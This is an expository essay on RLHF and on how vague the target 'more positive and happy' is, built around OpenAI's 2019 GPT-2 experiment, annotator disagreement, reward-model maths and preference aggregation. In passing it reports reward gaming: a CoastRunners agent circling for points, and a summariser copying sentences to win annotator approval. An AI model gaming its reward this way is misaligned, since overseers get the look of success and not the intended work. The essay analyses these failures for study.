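# "More positive" as an alignment target for language models, and who sets the criteria

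## Training a language model toward a chosen quality

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, published in September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next), to continue stories in a "positive and happy" way. That phrase is a simple example of an alignment target, a description of the behaviour that developers want training to produce in a model. The researchers paid people to read several continuations of the same passage and pick the happiest, and used these choices, rather than a written rule for recognising happiness, to train the model.

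Their GPT-2 had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. For each trial, the researchers took an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a large dataset of books, and had the model write four continuations of 24 tokens each. A token is a word or a piece of one, so the excerpt was a few sentences long and each continuation one or two. An annotator, a person paid to compare or rate model outputs (the paper says "labeler"), then chose the best continuation. The annotators worked through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and had a few lines of written instructions and about fifty examples that the researchers had labelled.

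In one excerpt, three frightened people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The original GPT-2 continued the scene in a neutral tone, with one of the visitors asking to speak to a police officer. In the trained model's version, the constable waved them in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales". Seven of the nine continuations that the paper prints from the trained model mention a smile.

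Five thousand comparisons were enough to train the model to write happier continuations. The researchers tested it against the original model on 1,024 fresh excerpts, with three annotators judging each, and the majority preferred the trained model's continuation in 88% of cases. The paper's introduction gives 86%, but the results table lists that figure for a sister task, in which GPT-2 learned to write vivid physical description. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, also gives 88% for the happy continuations. A model trained on 20,000 comparisons beat the 5,000-comparison model only 52% to 48%, and the paper's conclusion puts the number needed for good results at 2,500.

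The researchers also tried a version without human choices. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then rewarded GPT-2 for text that the classifier scored as positive. Annotators preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases, and the samples suggest why. In a scene with two hearths and a character rising to her feet, the classifier-trained model wrote, "I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." These lines would suit a hotel review, but a reader immediately notices that they are odd as a happy moment in a novel, which the classifier did not detect.

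The judges in the final comparison came from the same pool of annotators whose choices had trained the model, an arrangement Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". The 88% shows that training fit the annotators' choices, but not that those choices captured what the researchers cared about, and training on them rewards a model for matching any quirk in how the annotators worked. The figure is therefore strong evidence about what one group of people picked under one set of instructions, for passages a sentence or two long, but rather weak evidence about happiness in any wider sense.

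Researchers had mostly tried learning from human preferences on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI ran the experiment on cheerful fiction to bring the method closer to "machines talking to humans", partly because it hoped that criteria such as "don't lie" could one day enter training the same way. *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on scoring model outputs, places the experiment early in a line of work that went on to summarisation, instruction-following and general assistants. Preference training is still in use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that paid workers do "preference selection" to improve its models. It also reports that the training after the first stage aims at the values in a written constitution. AI models now supply some of the judgements as well, and Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human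 Feedback* that the exact balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

### From an instruction to a trained model

A language model acquires most of its ability in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text (web pages, in GPT-2's case). The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. The trained model can then continue almost any text plausibly. This stage trains only for plausibility, so the model will give a grim story a grim continuation if that is how such stories usually go.

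Fine-tuning continues training a language model from its existing parameters, on less material and for a narrower purpose. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 twice. The first time, they trained it on BookCorpus, still by predicting the next token, so that it would write like a book. The second time, they trained it toward a happy mood by having annotators choose between continuations, instead of hiring writers to supply happy ones for the model to imitate. Lambert points out that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

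The researchers ask annotators to pick the most positive and happy of four continuations of an excerpt. They use these picks to train a reward model, a second network that gives a numerical score to an excerpt and its continuation. Training adjusts the reward model until the annotator's pick tends to get the highest score of the four. GPT-2 then writes continuations, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure (learning by trial and reward) makes GPT-2 more likely to produce high-scoring text, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, defines it as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models.

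For the 5,000-comparison model, annotators judged 5,000 sets of four continuations, all written by the model before its mood training began. The reward model, which had learned only from the annotators' picks, then scored about two million continuations. GPT-2 was trained on those scores and never received the phrase "positive and happy". If the annotators understood the phrase differently from the researchers, or if the reward model learned the wrong thing from the annotators' picks, no later step would correct the error.

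Ziegler and colleagues suggest that so few comparisons were enough because the task was easy for a pretrained model. Earlier work had shown that such models can learn to classify sentiment, the favourable or unfavourable feeling that a text expresses, from very few labelled examples. On this explanation, GPT-2 could already write happy sentences, and the annotators' choices mainly trained it to write them more often. This is a guess, though a reasonable one, and it would mean that we can infer little from the small number of comparisons about how many a less familiar quality would need. The same paper used 60,000 comparisons for summarisation.

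### What a model might be aligned to

Even if every step of training goes as planned, what the model should learn from it remains an open question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates six things an AI system might align with: instructions, intentions, two kinds of preference, interests, and values. The three that matter most for a target like "more positive" are the instruction as worded, what the person giving it meant, and what is good for the people it affects.

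Wording alone is a poor guide. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. His modern example is CoastRunners, a racing game in which a software agent trained to maximise its score went in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race. A model that followed "most positive and happy" literally could have a widow laugh at the graveside. The researchers evidently didn't want this. They asked annotators about style, but they also wanted coherent continuations that kept to the subject, and they relied on the penalty for straying to get them.

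The gap between wording and meaning caused the researchers more trouble in the other half of their paper, where they trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The instructions told annotators to mark down inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. The researchers' best explanation for why annotators liked copies so much is that a copied sentence is usually accurate and quick to check. The trained model copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred its output to human-written summaries, but the researchers disagreed, and OpenAI conceded that the annotators' preferences "did not always match our own".

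Even if a model understands what people mean, they can intend something foolish or harmful, or form an intention based on bad information. Gabriel argues that this may be a reason to limit the role of intentions, however good an AI system becomes at following them. For example, someone who asks an assistant to be upbeat about a business plan may sincerely want that and then lose their savings. This makes it appealing to align a model with a person's interests, which include health, security, autonomy, relationships and the other things that make a life go well.

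But relying on interests creates problems too. In Gabriel's example, stealing may be in my interest, though that does not entitle me to steal, or an AI system to steal for me. Somebody also has to decide whose interests count and how to weigh one person's against another's. And a system that acts on its own view of what is good for people can overrule them. OpenAI's current Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave, tries to avoid these dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage that criticises models for following instructions only literally or optimising for immediate approval, and equally for privately deciding what someone "really" wants. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI adds that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Gabriel uses interests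 more modestly, to set a rough boundary: whatever else AI systems do, they should not act to people's detriment. That seems more workable, since people can agree that something is harmful without agreeing on what the best life looks like.

The annotators' picks do not fit neatly anywhere in this scheme. They look like preferences, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that developers rely heavily on human preferences in practice, although these may be underspecified, misinformed or harmful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences can serve as proxies for values but should not be the target themselves. In the 2019 experiment, however, the picks were not quite preferences even in the ordinary sense. Scale's annotators were paid to apply somebody else's criterion, as they understood it, rather than to say what they would like to read, so an annotator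 who liked bleak novels would still have had to pick the more positive text.

Most of this makes little practical difference for one cheerful sentence in a story, because the wording, the intention and the reader's good are closely aligned, and making a fictional policeman too cheerful harms nobody. It matters more when the same kind of training shapes an assistant that people ask about their money or health, and three questions then need answers.

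One question is whether the target is well defined. "Positive and happy" could describe a mood, a manner or an outcome for the characters. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) discusses whether a similar remark, "the AI should be fun", counts as a value at all, and what kind of information an alignment target should consist of.

Another question is who decides what the criteria are. In 2019 a handful of researchers chose the wording, annotators interpreted it, and Scale filtered out annotators whose answers were not good enough. That is normal for a research demonstration, but when a product is widely used, its users, the wider public and governments can all claim a say. Gabriel asks what would give anyone the right to choose when people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value.

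The last question is how the target relates to aligned behaviour in general. Training a model to be more positive might also make it more honest and useful, or it might make it less so. The 2019 result cannot settle this, because its annotators judged invented stories, in which a happy sentence cannot be factually wrong.

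## What the words "more positive" leave open

The annotators' instructions for the happy-story task take up only a few lines in an appendix to Ziegler and colleagues' paper. Annotators had to choose "the most positive and happy continuation", considering the moods of the characters and narrator and the mood that the events and descriptions implied. They also had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as "strongly negative" and never choose it, even if it expressed a positive attitude.

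The bullet point on moods lists three things to consider but gives no way of weighing them. If a cheerful narrator describes a miserable character, the annotator has to decide which mood counts for more. The researchers' own labelled examples may have helped, and they are the reason the paper gives for saying that the instructions "do not completely define the task". But the examples could only show how the researchers resolved particular conflicts, if they included any, so annotators had to guess the general rule.

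The bullet point on offensive content adds a standard of acceptability to what is otherwise a measure of feeling. An explicit love scene can be very happy, and the wording allows for this, but annotators still had to choose a funeral scene over it. OpenAI had obvious reasons not to want a model that writes pornography, but nobody could infer this rule from the words "positive and happy". The rule also leaves annotators to decide what counts as offensive, and to whom.

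A programming error later showed how strongly this rule affected the reward. The error flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward the lowest-scoring text. It also flipped the sign of the penalty for straying from ordinary language, which kept the output fluent. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening, and the researchers, who were asleep, only noticed when training had finished. Explicit text, rather than the grief or cruelty one might expect, was at the bottom of their happiness scale. Picking the best of four continuations produces this order almost automatically, because a sad continuation is sometimes the happiest of a gloomy set, while an explicit one should never be picked.

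### Five readings of "positive"

Even without the rule on offensive content, "positive" has at least five relevant meanings. It can describe the characters' mood, the narration's tone, or how good the events are for the people involved, and the instructions include versions of all three. It can also describe friendliness towards the reader, or approval of the topic, as in a favourable review.

The trained model's samples mix these readings. In one excerpt, a character called Quinn promises a story about Paul Gibson, who chairs a board of supervisors. All three of the model's continuations praise Gibson, and one calls him "a true gentleman". In the police-station scene, the model makes the constable smile. The annotators' picks seem to have rewarded both approval of somebody and a good mood, though the two are different.

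An invented example shows how far the readings can diverge. Suppose the opening is: "The ferry was two hours late. Tom stood on the quay with his suitcase and looked across at the island where he had grown up." The model offers four continuations:

- **A.** "He was grinning. They were good, trusting people over there, and not one of them suspected that he had started the fire."
- **B.** "He felt calm, if a little bored. In the mailbag beside him lay the letter that would free his innocent brother."
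- **C.** "The morning sparkled, and gulls danced over the bright water. He had never felt so lonely."
- **D.** "Cheer up, dear reader, you at least need never go there. It was a mean, ugly little place, and he was sick of it."

| Reading of "positive" | Ranking, highest first |
|---|---|
| Mood of the characters | A, B, D, C |
| Tone of the narration | C, then A and B level, then D |
| Goodness of the events | B, then C and D level, then A |
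| Attitude to the reader | D, then A, B and C level |
| Approval of the topic (the island) | A, then B and C level, then D |

No two rankings match, and each continuation comes first on at least one reading. A has the happiest character and the worst events, because Tom is delighted at getting away with arson. People could dispute some of these placements, which would add to the disagreement. For example, D's narrator is scornful, but some readers would find him funny.

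This is why "more positive" gives only a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. The instructions mention three readings, which are how positive a continuation is in its characters' mood, its narration and its events. One continuation is indisputably more positive than another if it scores at least as high on all three and higher on at least one. This rule ranks only one of the six pairs that the four continuations make, placing B above D. In every other pair, each continuation scores higher than the other on at least one reading. If attitude to the reader also counts, D scores higher than B on it, and the rule no longer ranks any pair.

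An annotator still has to pick one continuation, and so in effect chooses weights and ranks by *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃. Someone who cares mostly about how Tom feels will pick A, the arsonist. Someone who cares mostly about what happens will pick B, and someone who cares mostly about the prose may pick C. All three have followed the instructions. The instructions exclude only D, because B is at least as good on every reading they mention.

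This example was constructed so that the readings disagree, but in ordinary fiction they often agree. A constable who smiles and waves people in is more positive than a neutral one on almost any reading. But the annotators mostly compared continuations that one model had written for the same opening. Ziegler and colleagues say that such comparisons have no "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the outputs are similar. When no continuation is clearly happier overall, the annotator's own weighting of the different readings can easily decide the choice.

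### How sentiment researchers define sentiment

Researchers in sentiment analysis, which uses programs to detect opinion and feeling in text, have struggled with the same ambiguity for years. In *Reflections on Sentiment/Opinion Analysis*, Li and Hovy (2015) complained that the field had published "disappointingly little" about what a sentiment or an opinion is. Little had changed by 2023, when Venkit, Srinath and colleagues reviewed 189 papers for *The Sentiment Problem* and found that fewer than 5% tried to define sentiment. Only 2 of the 60 papers on applications did so, although many of them dealt with health or government policy, and only 2 of the 62 papers on models and datasets did.

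This is partly because the word's technical meaning drifted. According to Venkit and colleagues, the term probably began with attempts to gauge the market from stock message boards, then came to mean an overall opinion of the thing under review when it was applied to product reviews. By 2009, researchers working with Twitter posts were also using it for a personal feeling. The survey lists eight competing frameworks, including the author's attitude to a topic, the author's feelings, and emoticons as a stand-in for either. The models and datasets used eleven different metrics. This history helps explain why OpenAI's Amazon-review classifier, which had learned to detect approval of a product rather than a happy mood, was a poor guide to happy fiction.

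*A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) lists nine kinds of sentence that annotators find hard to label as positive or negative. "The war has created millions of refugees" describes something terrible without showing how the speaker feels. "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" is good news only for one side. A politician who tweets about a rival's past misconduct may have a low opinion of the rival but be in a very good mood.

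Mohammad proposes two questionnaires. The simple one asks what kind of language the speaker is using and instructs respondents to give the answer that most people would agree with. It has separate options for mixed language and for sarcasm, so whoever uses the data can decide later how to treat a sarcastic sentence. OpenAI could similarly have used a separate question for offensive content instead of placing it at the bottom of a scale of happiness. The more detailed one asks for the speaker's emotional state, the main target of the speaker's opinion, the speaker's attitude to that target, and how most people regard it. These questions separate several of the readings above. Mohammad's later survey, *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), also distinguishes detecting the writer's sentiment from detecting the reader's.

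Mohammad warns, however, that annotators may not understand the differences between more detailed questions, or may not care to, and that complicated instructions can be counterproductive. Short instructions rely on a native speaker's intuition, which is often quite good. This is a defence of OpenAI's two bullet points, since a page of rules for weighing narrator against character might well have confused annotators more and produced worse data.

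*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines why three research assistants disagreed about the emotions in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. After reading the book, they labelled it roughly sentence by sentence, choosing up to three of eight emotions each time. Agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. An emotion in fiction may lie in an explicit word, a character's state, the reader's response or a sentence's place in the story, and annotation guidelines rarely specify which of these counts.

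Agreement was low for several reasons. Some pairs of emotions overlapped, so annotators regularly chose different labels for the same passage. The assistants also differed in which emotions they were willing to assign together. One of them assigned an emotion to only 184 of the 1,677 passages, while the other two did so for 1,593 and 1,369. Those blanks lower the agreement score without reflecting different interpretations of Hemingway. In a second dataset, where people rated each emotion from 0 to 3, Öhman and colleagues could separate disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about how strong it was.

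Different causes of disagreement call for different remedies. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) reports a distinction between ambiguous items, subjective annotators and underspecified tasks. If two people disagree about A and B because one is judging Tom's mood and the other is judging the events, the task is underspecified, and a clearer instruction would help. If they disagree about whether D's narrator is funny, a clearer instruction probably would not help. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates both kinds of disagreement from error, where an annotator has misread the guidelines or stopped paying attention. A majority vote hides these differences, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) warns that a single majority label can bias the results of subjective tasks such as sentiment analysis.

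### Whether the measure fits the idea

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) bring to computing the vocabulary that social scientists have long used for measuring things nobody can observe directly. A construct is the abstract thing that researchers want to measure, such as socioeconomic status. An operationalisation is the way they turn it into a measurement, for example by using income. Construct validity is how meaningful and useful the resulting measurements are as measurements of that construct. A measure that uses income alone would place an artist with a large fortune and a small income too low. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and that people have to support it with argument.

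Two parts of construct validity are especially useful here. A measure has content validity if it captures everything relevant to the construct and leaves out what is irrelevant. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't accidentally pick up something else. Venkit and colleagues give an example of poor discriminant validity. They tested TextBlob, a widely available sentiment program, which scored "I am a tall person" at 0.00, "I am a beautiful person" at 0.85 and "I am a blind person" at −0.50. The last sentence expresses no negative feeling, so its score presumably reflects how people write about blindness.

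OpenAI's rule on offensive content fails in a similar way if the construct is happiness, since it lowers the score of happy text for a reason unrelated to happiness. But if the construct is text that OpenAI would like its model to write, the rule improves the measure, because acceptability is part of that construct. Whether the rule is a flaw depends on what the researchers were trying to measure, which the phrase "positive and happy" only partly describes.

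Some constructs are also contested, meaning that people understand them in different ways that may conflict. Jacobs and Wallach's main example is fairness. Some research traditions require settling on one understanding before measuring anything, while others only require researchers to state which one they are using. Jacobs and Wallach find the latter more practical. They also argue that many disputes about how to measure fairness are really disputes about values, and that people should have them openly rather than in mathematical form, which those most affected find harder to follow. The weights in the ferry example look like a technical detail, but choosing them involves a value judgment about whether an ending that leaves the arsonist content counts as happy.

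The same problem arises when AI models do the judging. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models as judges of other models' outputs. Replacing the annotators with a model might make the judgements more consistent, but someone would still have to show that the model was judging the right thing.

### Four tests of a well-defined target

None of these works sets out when an alignment target is well defined. The four tests below are an original attempt to combine their concerns, not an established standard:

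1. Competent judges agree. People who understand the wording and make an honest effort mostly rank outputs the same way.
2. The ranking covers the cases that the model will face after training, as well as the ones that annotators saw.
3. The output at the top of the ranking is what the designers wanted.
4. Somebody has the standing to settle whatever the wording leaves open.

Annotators probably agree well on which text is "more positive" when the difference is large, but poorly when it is small. Ziegler and colleagues found that even people who understood the task in the same way often disagreed, and they doubt that averaging more labels fully solves the problem. For summaries, they suggest asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a text, since two people who disagree about its worst fault may still agree that both faults are there. Annotators who simply counted smiles would agree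 almost perfectly, but as Öhman and colleagues point out, high agreement does not prove that annotators have captured what they were asked about.

A bigger weakness is that the instructions are suited to short pieces of fiction, which have characters, events and a narrator. If somebody asks an assistant whether a lump might be cancer, the reply has no characters, and it can be positive mainly by being friendly or giving good news. The instructions do not mention friendliness, and the news should depend on the facts. A developer who reused the phrase "positive and happy" for an assistant would be changing most of what it measures.

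Testing the top of the ranking matters because training pushes a model toward the highest scores, while annotators compare ordinary continuations that mostly lie in the middle. A ranking can be sensible in the middle and still have something unwanted at either end. The sign error accidentally tested the low end, where the model's output was very different from the opposite of happiness.

*How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) describes three steps in making a target: a high-level idea, a detailed specification that society can discuss, and an encoding that a training process can use. In the 2019 experiment, the idea was happy stories, the specification was the two bullet points and the examples, and the encoding was the annotators' picks. Because the specification was so thin, annotators settled most of the conflicts themselves, one pick at a time, though nobody had hired them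 for their views on what makes a story happy. Juggins argues that the power in such a system lies with the process that sets the target, so a thin specification moves some of that power to whoever fills the gaps.

### Why not define it by the procedure?

A sceptic could reply that these tests are too demanding. An operational definition defines a quality by the procedure that measures it, so "more positive" would simply mean whatever annotators choose under these instructions. This reply has merit. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even height needs conventions, such as whether shoes and hair count, and whether sitting height is more relevant for a person who uses a wheelchair. Once people have agreed on the conventions, nobody worries about what height really is. Human annotation is also one of the eight frameworks for sentiment that Venkit and colleagues list. Juggins notes that Anthropic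 trained an early assistant to be "helpful and harmless" without a written specification, so crowd workers' ratings and other training data ended up defining the words. OpenAI also got happier stories without first developing a theory of happiness.

For reporting an experiment, this seems right, since others can check the result by repeating the procedure.

Defining "more positive" as whatever annotators choose works less well for a target, because the procedure could then never be wrong. If a good summary were whatever annotators chose, the summarising model that copied whole sentences would have been a success. Ziegler and colleagues instead described "a mismatch" between the quality they wanted and what the annotators evaluated. That complaint only makes sense if they had an idea of a good summary that did not depend on the procedure. They also printed samples of the happy continuations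 so that readers could judge for themselves, which would be pointless if "happy" just meant whatever the annotators chose.

The procedure is also much harder to keep constant than the conventions for measuring height. It includes the researchers' examples, Scale's filtering and the people working that week. By this definition, a change in any of them changes the meaning of "more positive", even though the words stay the same. In the Hemingway study, one assistant's habit of leaving passages blank would help define emotion in the novel.

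If annotators' choices define "more positive," the definition does not cover text that no annotator has judged. Only the reward model scored the continuations that GPT-2 wrote during its mood training, so for that text "more positive" meant whatever the reward model scored higher.

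## From human judgements to a reward score

An annotator's pick shows only that one continuation seemed happier to one person than the three beside it. To turn thousands of picks into a score for any continuation, Ziegler and colleagues assumed that the higher a continuation's score is, relative to the others on offer, the likelier an annotator is to choose it. If four continuations have scores *r*(1) to *r*(4), the probability that an annotator chooses continuation *b* is

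P(*b*) = exp(*r*(*b*)) / [exp(*r*(1)) + exp(*r*(2)) + exp(*r*(3)) + exp(*r*(4))]

where exp(*r*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *r*. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%.

The researchers knew the picks but not the scores, so they trained the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the annotators' picks as probable as possible. If an annotator chose the continuation at 61%, the scores need little change, but if the annotator chose one of those at 8%, training raises that continuation's score and lowers the others. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which here should be the negative logarithm of the pick's probability. Equation 1 in the paper omits the minus sign, so taken literally it would train the reward model to give the annotators' favourites the lowest scores. This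 is presumably a misprint, since the trained language model did write happier stories.

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four scores changes nothing. The researchers therefore had to choose a scale, and they gave the original model's continuations an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which most later work on reward models uses. In that model, a difference of 1 means people choose the higher-scoring text about 73% of the time.

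A difference in score therefore measures how reliably people choose one text over another, rather than how much happier the chosen text is. A small improvement that nearly everyone notices can earn more reward than a large one that some people dispute. For example, if a constable who smiles faintly beats one who doesn't in 95% of comparisons, the fitted difference is about 2.9. If most readers find a wedding scene far happier than the faint smile, but a quarter find it cloying and choose the smile, the wedding scene scores only about 1.1 higher than the smile.

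### Why annotators chose instead of rating

In an earlier version of the task, annotators rated continuations from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, since it shows whether a set of four is cheerful or gloomy overall, but the ratings proved hard to use. Two good annotators could rank the same texts identically but use the scale differently, one giving a pleasant scene a 6 and the other a 9, so the researchers had to convert the ratings to a common scale. The ratings also drifted during training as annotators adjusted to the model's changing output, so a 7 late in training didn't mean what it had at the start. When most ratings were 7s and 8s, an annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, such as always entering one of those two numbers.

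Choosing the best of four avoids these problems because an annotator only compares texts read side by side. The annotator also reads the opening only once for four continuations, and the researchers' tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings. The drawback is that each choice is relative to the other three texts. The happiest of four funeral scenes and the happiest of four wedding scenes both count as wins, and the annotators' choices cannot show which of the two is happier.

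### How far the annotators agreed

The researchers had five different annotators answer each question in a 5% subset to check how often people made the same choice. Two of the paper's authors also answered a sample of 100 of these questions for each of two tasks.

| Who is compared | Happy stories | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
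| An author and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives the figure for authors and annotators as 38% on happy stories, instead of 44%, and 46% on summaries. Both numbers match the appendix's figures for two annotators, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.

The low agreement rate of 38% does not by itself show that annotators had different ideas of happiness. Two people described by the same scores, choosing independently with the probabilities in the first example (61%, 22%, 8% and 8%), would make the same choice only 44% of the time. The four continuations were often similar, so many picks must have been close to random. Even the authors, who presumably knew what they meant by "positive and happy", disagreed on 38% of the questions.

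The rest of the gap, from 62% down to 38%, could come from carelessness or from different readings of the instructions. If the annotators had shared a reading of "happy" that differed from the authors', they should have agreed with each other more than with the authors. The table shows that on happy stories they agreed slightly more with the authors, as we would expect if they were trying to apply the authors' criterion but often made mistakes. On summaries they agreed more with each other, which fits the researchers' suspicion that annotators were checking for copied sentences, something the authors did not do. The margins of error are about five points for any figure involving an author, so this evidence is only suggestive.

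The quality checks make it harder still to separate carelessness from different readings. Scale mixed test questions in with the real ones, using questions on which several trusted annotators had already agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. This removes people who aren't reading, but it can also remove someone with a consistent but unusual idea of a happy story. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) notes a similar selection effect in a later OpenAI project, which chose annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers.

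More recent data suggest that different preferences can cause more disagreement than mistakes do. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of human judgements about assistants' replies. In the first, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies, and they disagreed about which was better in 39% of cases, even after the researchers set aside pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. In the second, which had three to five annotators per pair, they disagreed in 24% of cases. The researchers then examined samples of the disagreements by hand and allowed each to have several causes. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first collection and 44% in the second. Errors in the replies, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%.

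Those judges were comparing whole replies for general quality, which leaves more room for disagreement than judging the mood of a sentence or two. But "aesthetic taste" is also on the list, and it appears in 14% and 22% of the disagreements, mostly over requests for creative writing. This category is the closest to OpenAI's happy stories.

### A classifier's definition of the same word

The comparison is between two operational definitions of "positive": whatever annotators choose and whatever the Amazon-review classifier scores highly. The model trained on human choices won in 77% of contexts.

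The classifier was far more consistent than the human labellers, since it gives a text the same score every time. Its training set was probably also much larger than a few thousand comparisons, since Amazon reviews are plentiful. People still preferred the model trained on the noisy human choices. Random errors in those choices partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, whereas the classifier scored approval as happiness every time. However, the judges who compared the two models followed the same instructions as the human labellers, which gave the model trained on human choices an advantage. Judges asked to pick the most favourable product review might well have preferred the model trained with the classifier.

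The researchers also used the classifier as an artificial annotator that always picked the continuation it scored higher. They needed 20,000 to 60,000 of its picks to train a model nearly as well as they could by using the classifier's scores directly. That is many more than the 5,000 human comparisons, though the artificial test used a smaller GPT-2, and nobody knows the best achievable result on the human task. The model trained on 5,000 comparisons may have satisfied the judges and still fallen well short of what annotators would like best.

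Researchers kept using classifiers this way because the true score is known. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular method for training on preferences without a separate reward model, includes a test in which a model continues film reviews from their first 2 to 8 tokens. A ready-made sentiment classifier provides the "ground-truth" reward. GPT-2 wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores, not human judgements, decided all six pairwise comparisons within each set of four. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same classifier on the same collection of reviews.

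This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, since a method that cannot raise a known score is unlikely to raise an unknown one. "Positive" also comes closer to meaning approval in a film review than in a novel. But success on the task shows only that a method can raise the classifier's score. It provides no evidence that readers would find the text more positive.

### When annotators use different readings

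Pooling annotators' choices does little harm if they differ only through random error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the error has the same distribution for every option, and that distribution is not too unusual, the fitted scores rank options by their average value to the annotators.

Different readings of the instructions cause more trouble. The reward model receives a text and an annotator's choice, but not whether the annotator was judging the character's mood or the events. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, which is in effect each option's average win rate against the others. The annotators never agreed to this voting rule, and the designers may not know they are using it.

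Continuations A, B and C from the ferry example illustrate this. A has Tom grinning about his arson, B has the letter that will free his innocent brother, and C has the sparkling but lonely morning. Suppose 60% of annotators judge by Tom's mood and rank them A, B, C, while 40% judge by the events and rank them B, C, A.

| Continuation | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
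|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although most annotators put A first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these win rates puts B about 0.3 above A and about 1.5 above C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The formula gives each continuation a single number, so it cannot match all three pairwise results, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

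The outcome here seems fairly good. B is nobody's last choice, and many people would be glad that the arsonist lost. But the rule counts only how each person orders the options, not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. The poorer minority needs the information badly, but training on pooled comparisons leads the assistant to mention the grants less. A better fitting procedure would not reliably help, because comparisons alone do not always contain enough information to recover average value. A rule that gave weight to intensity could also be dangerous, since it would favour whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

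The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, but in 2019 annotators chose the best of four. The difference can change the winner. If annotators always saw A, B and C together and picked one, 60% would pick A, 40% would pick B and nobody would pick C, so the fitted scores would put A first. The format of the question can therefore determine which reading of "happy" wins, even when every annotator's opinion stays the same, and we can't infer from the Borda result which reading prevailed in OpenAI's experiment.

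People can also manipulate a voting rule by misreporting their preferences. If the people who judge by Tom's mood pretended to like B least, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6. Scale's paid annotators had little reason to do this, but people with a stake in how a model behaves might. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that other training methods also each implicitly define a collective decision rule. It adds that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous range of outputs and changes as more judgements come in.

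### Keeping disagreement in the score

One response is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each text instead of a single number. In the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the range is wide when people judge a text by conflicting standards and narrow when everyone values it similarly. In the ferry example, A's range would be wide and B's fairly narrow.

They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by which reply was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The reward model did not receive the criterion used for each pair. When they trained it on each half separately, the text itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. The figure fell to 53% on the combined data, which showed that the method could be used to detect that information was missing.

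The researchers then used the ranges to make scoring more cautious. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time when they used its average scores, but 13% when they used the pessimistic end of each range. With the pessimistic scores, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

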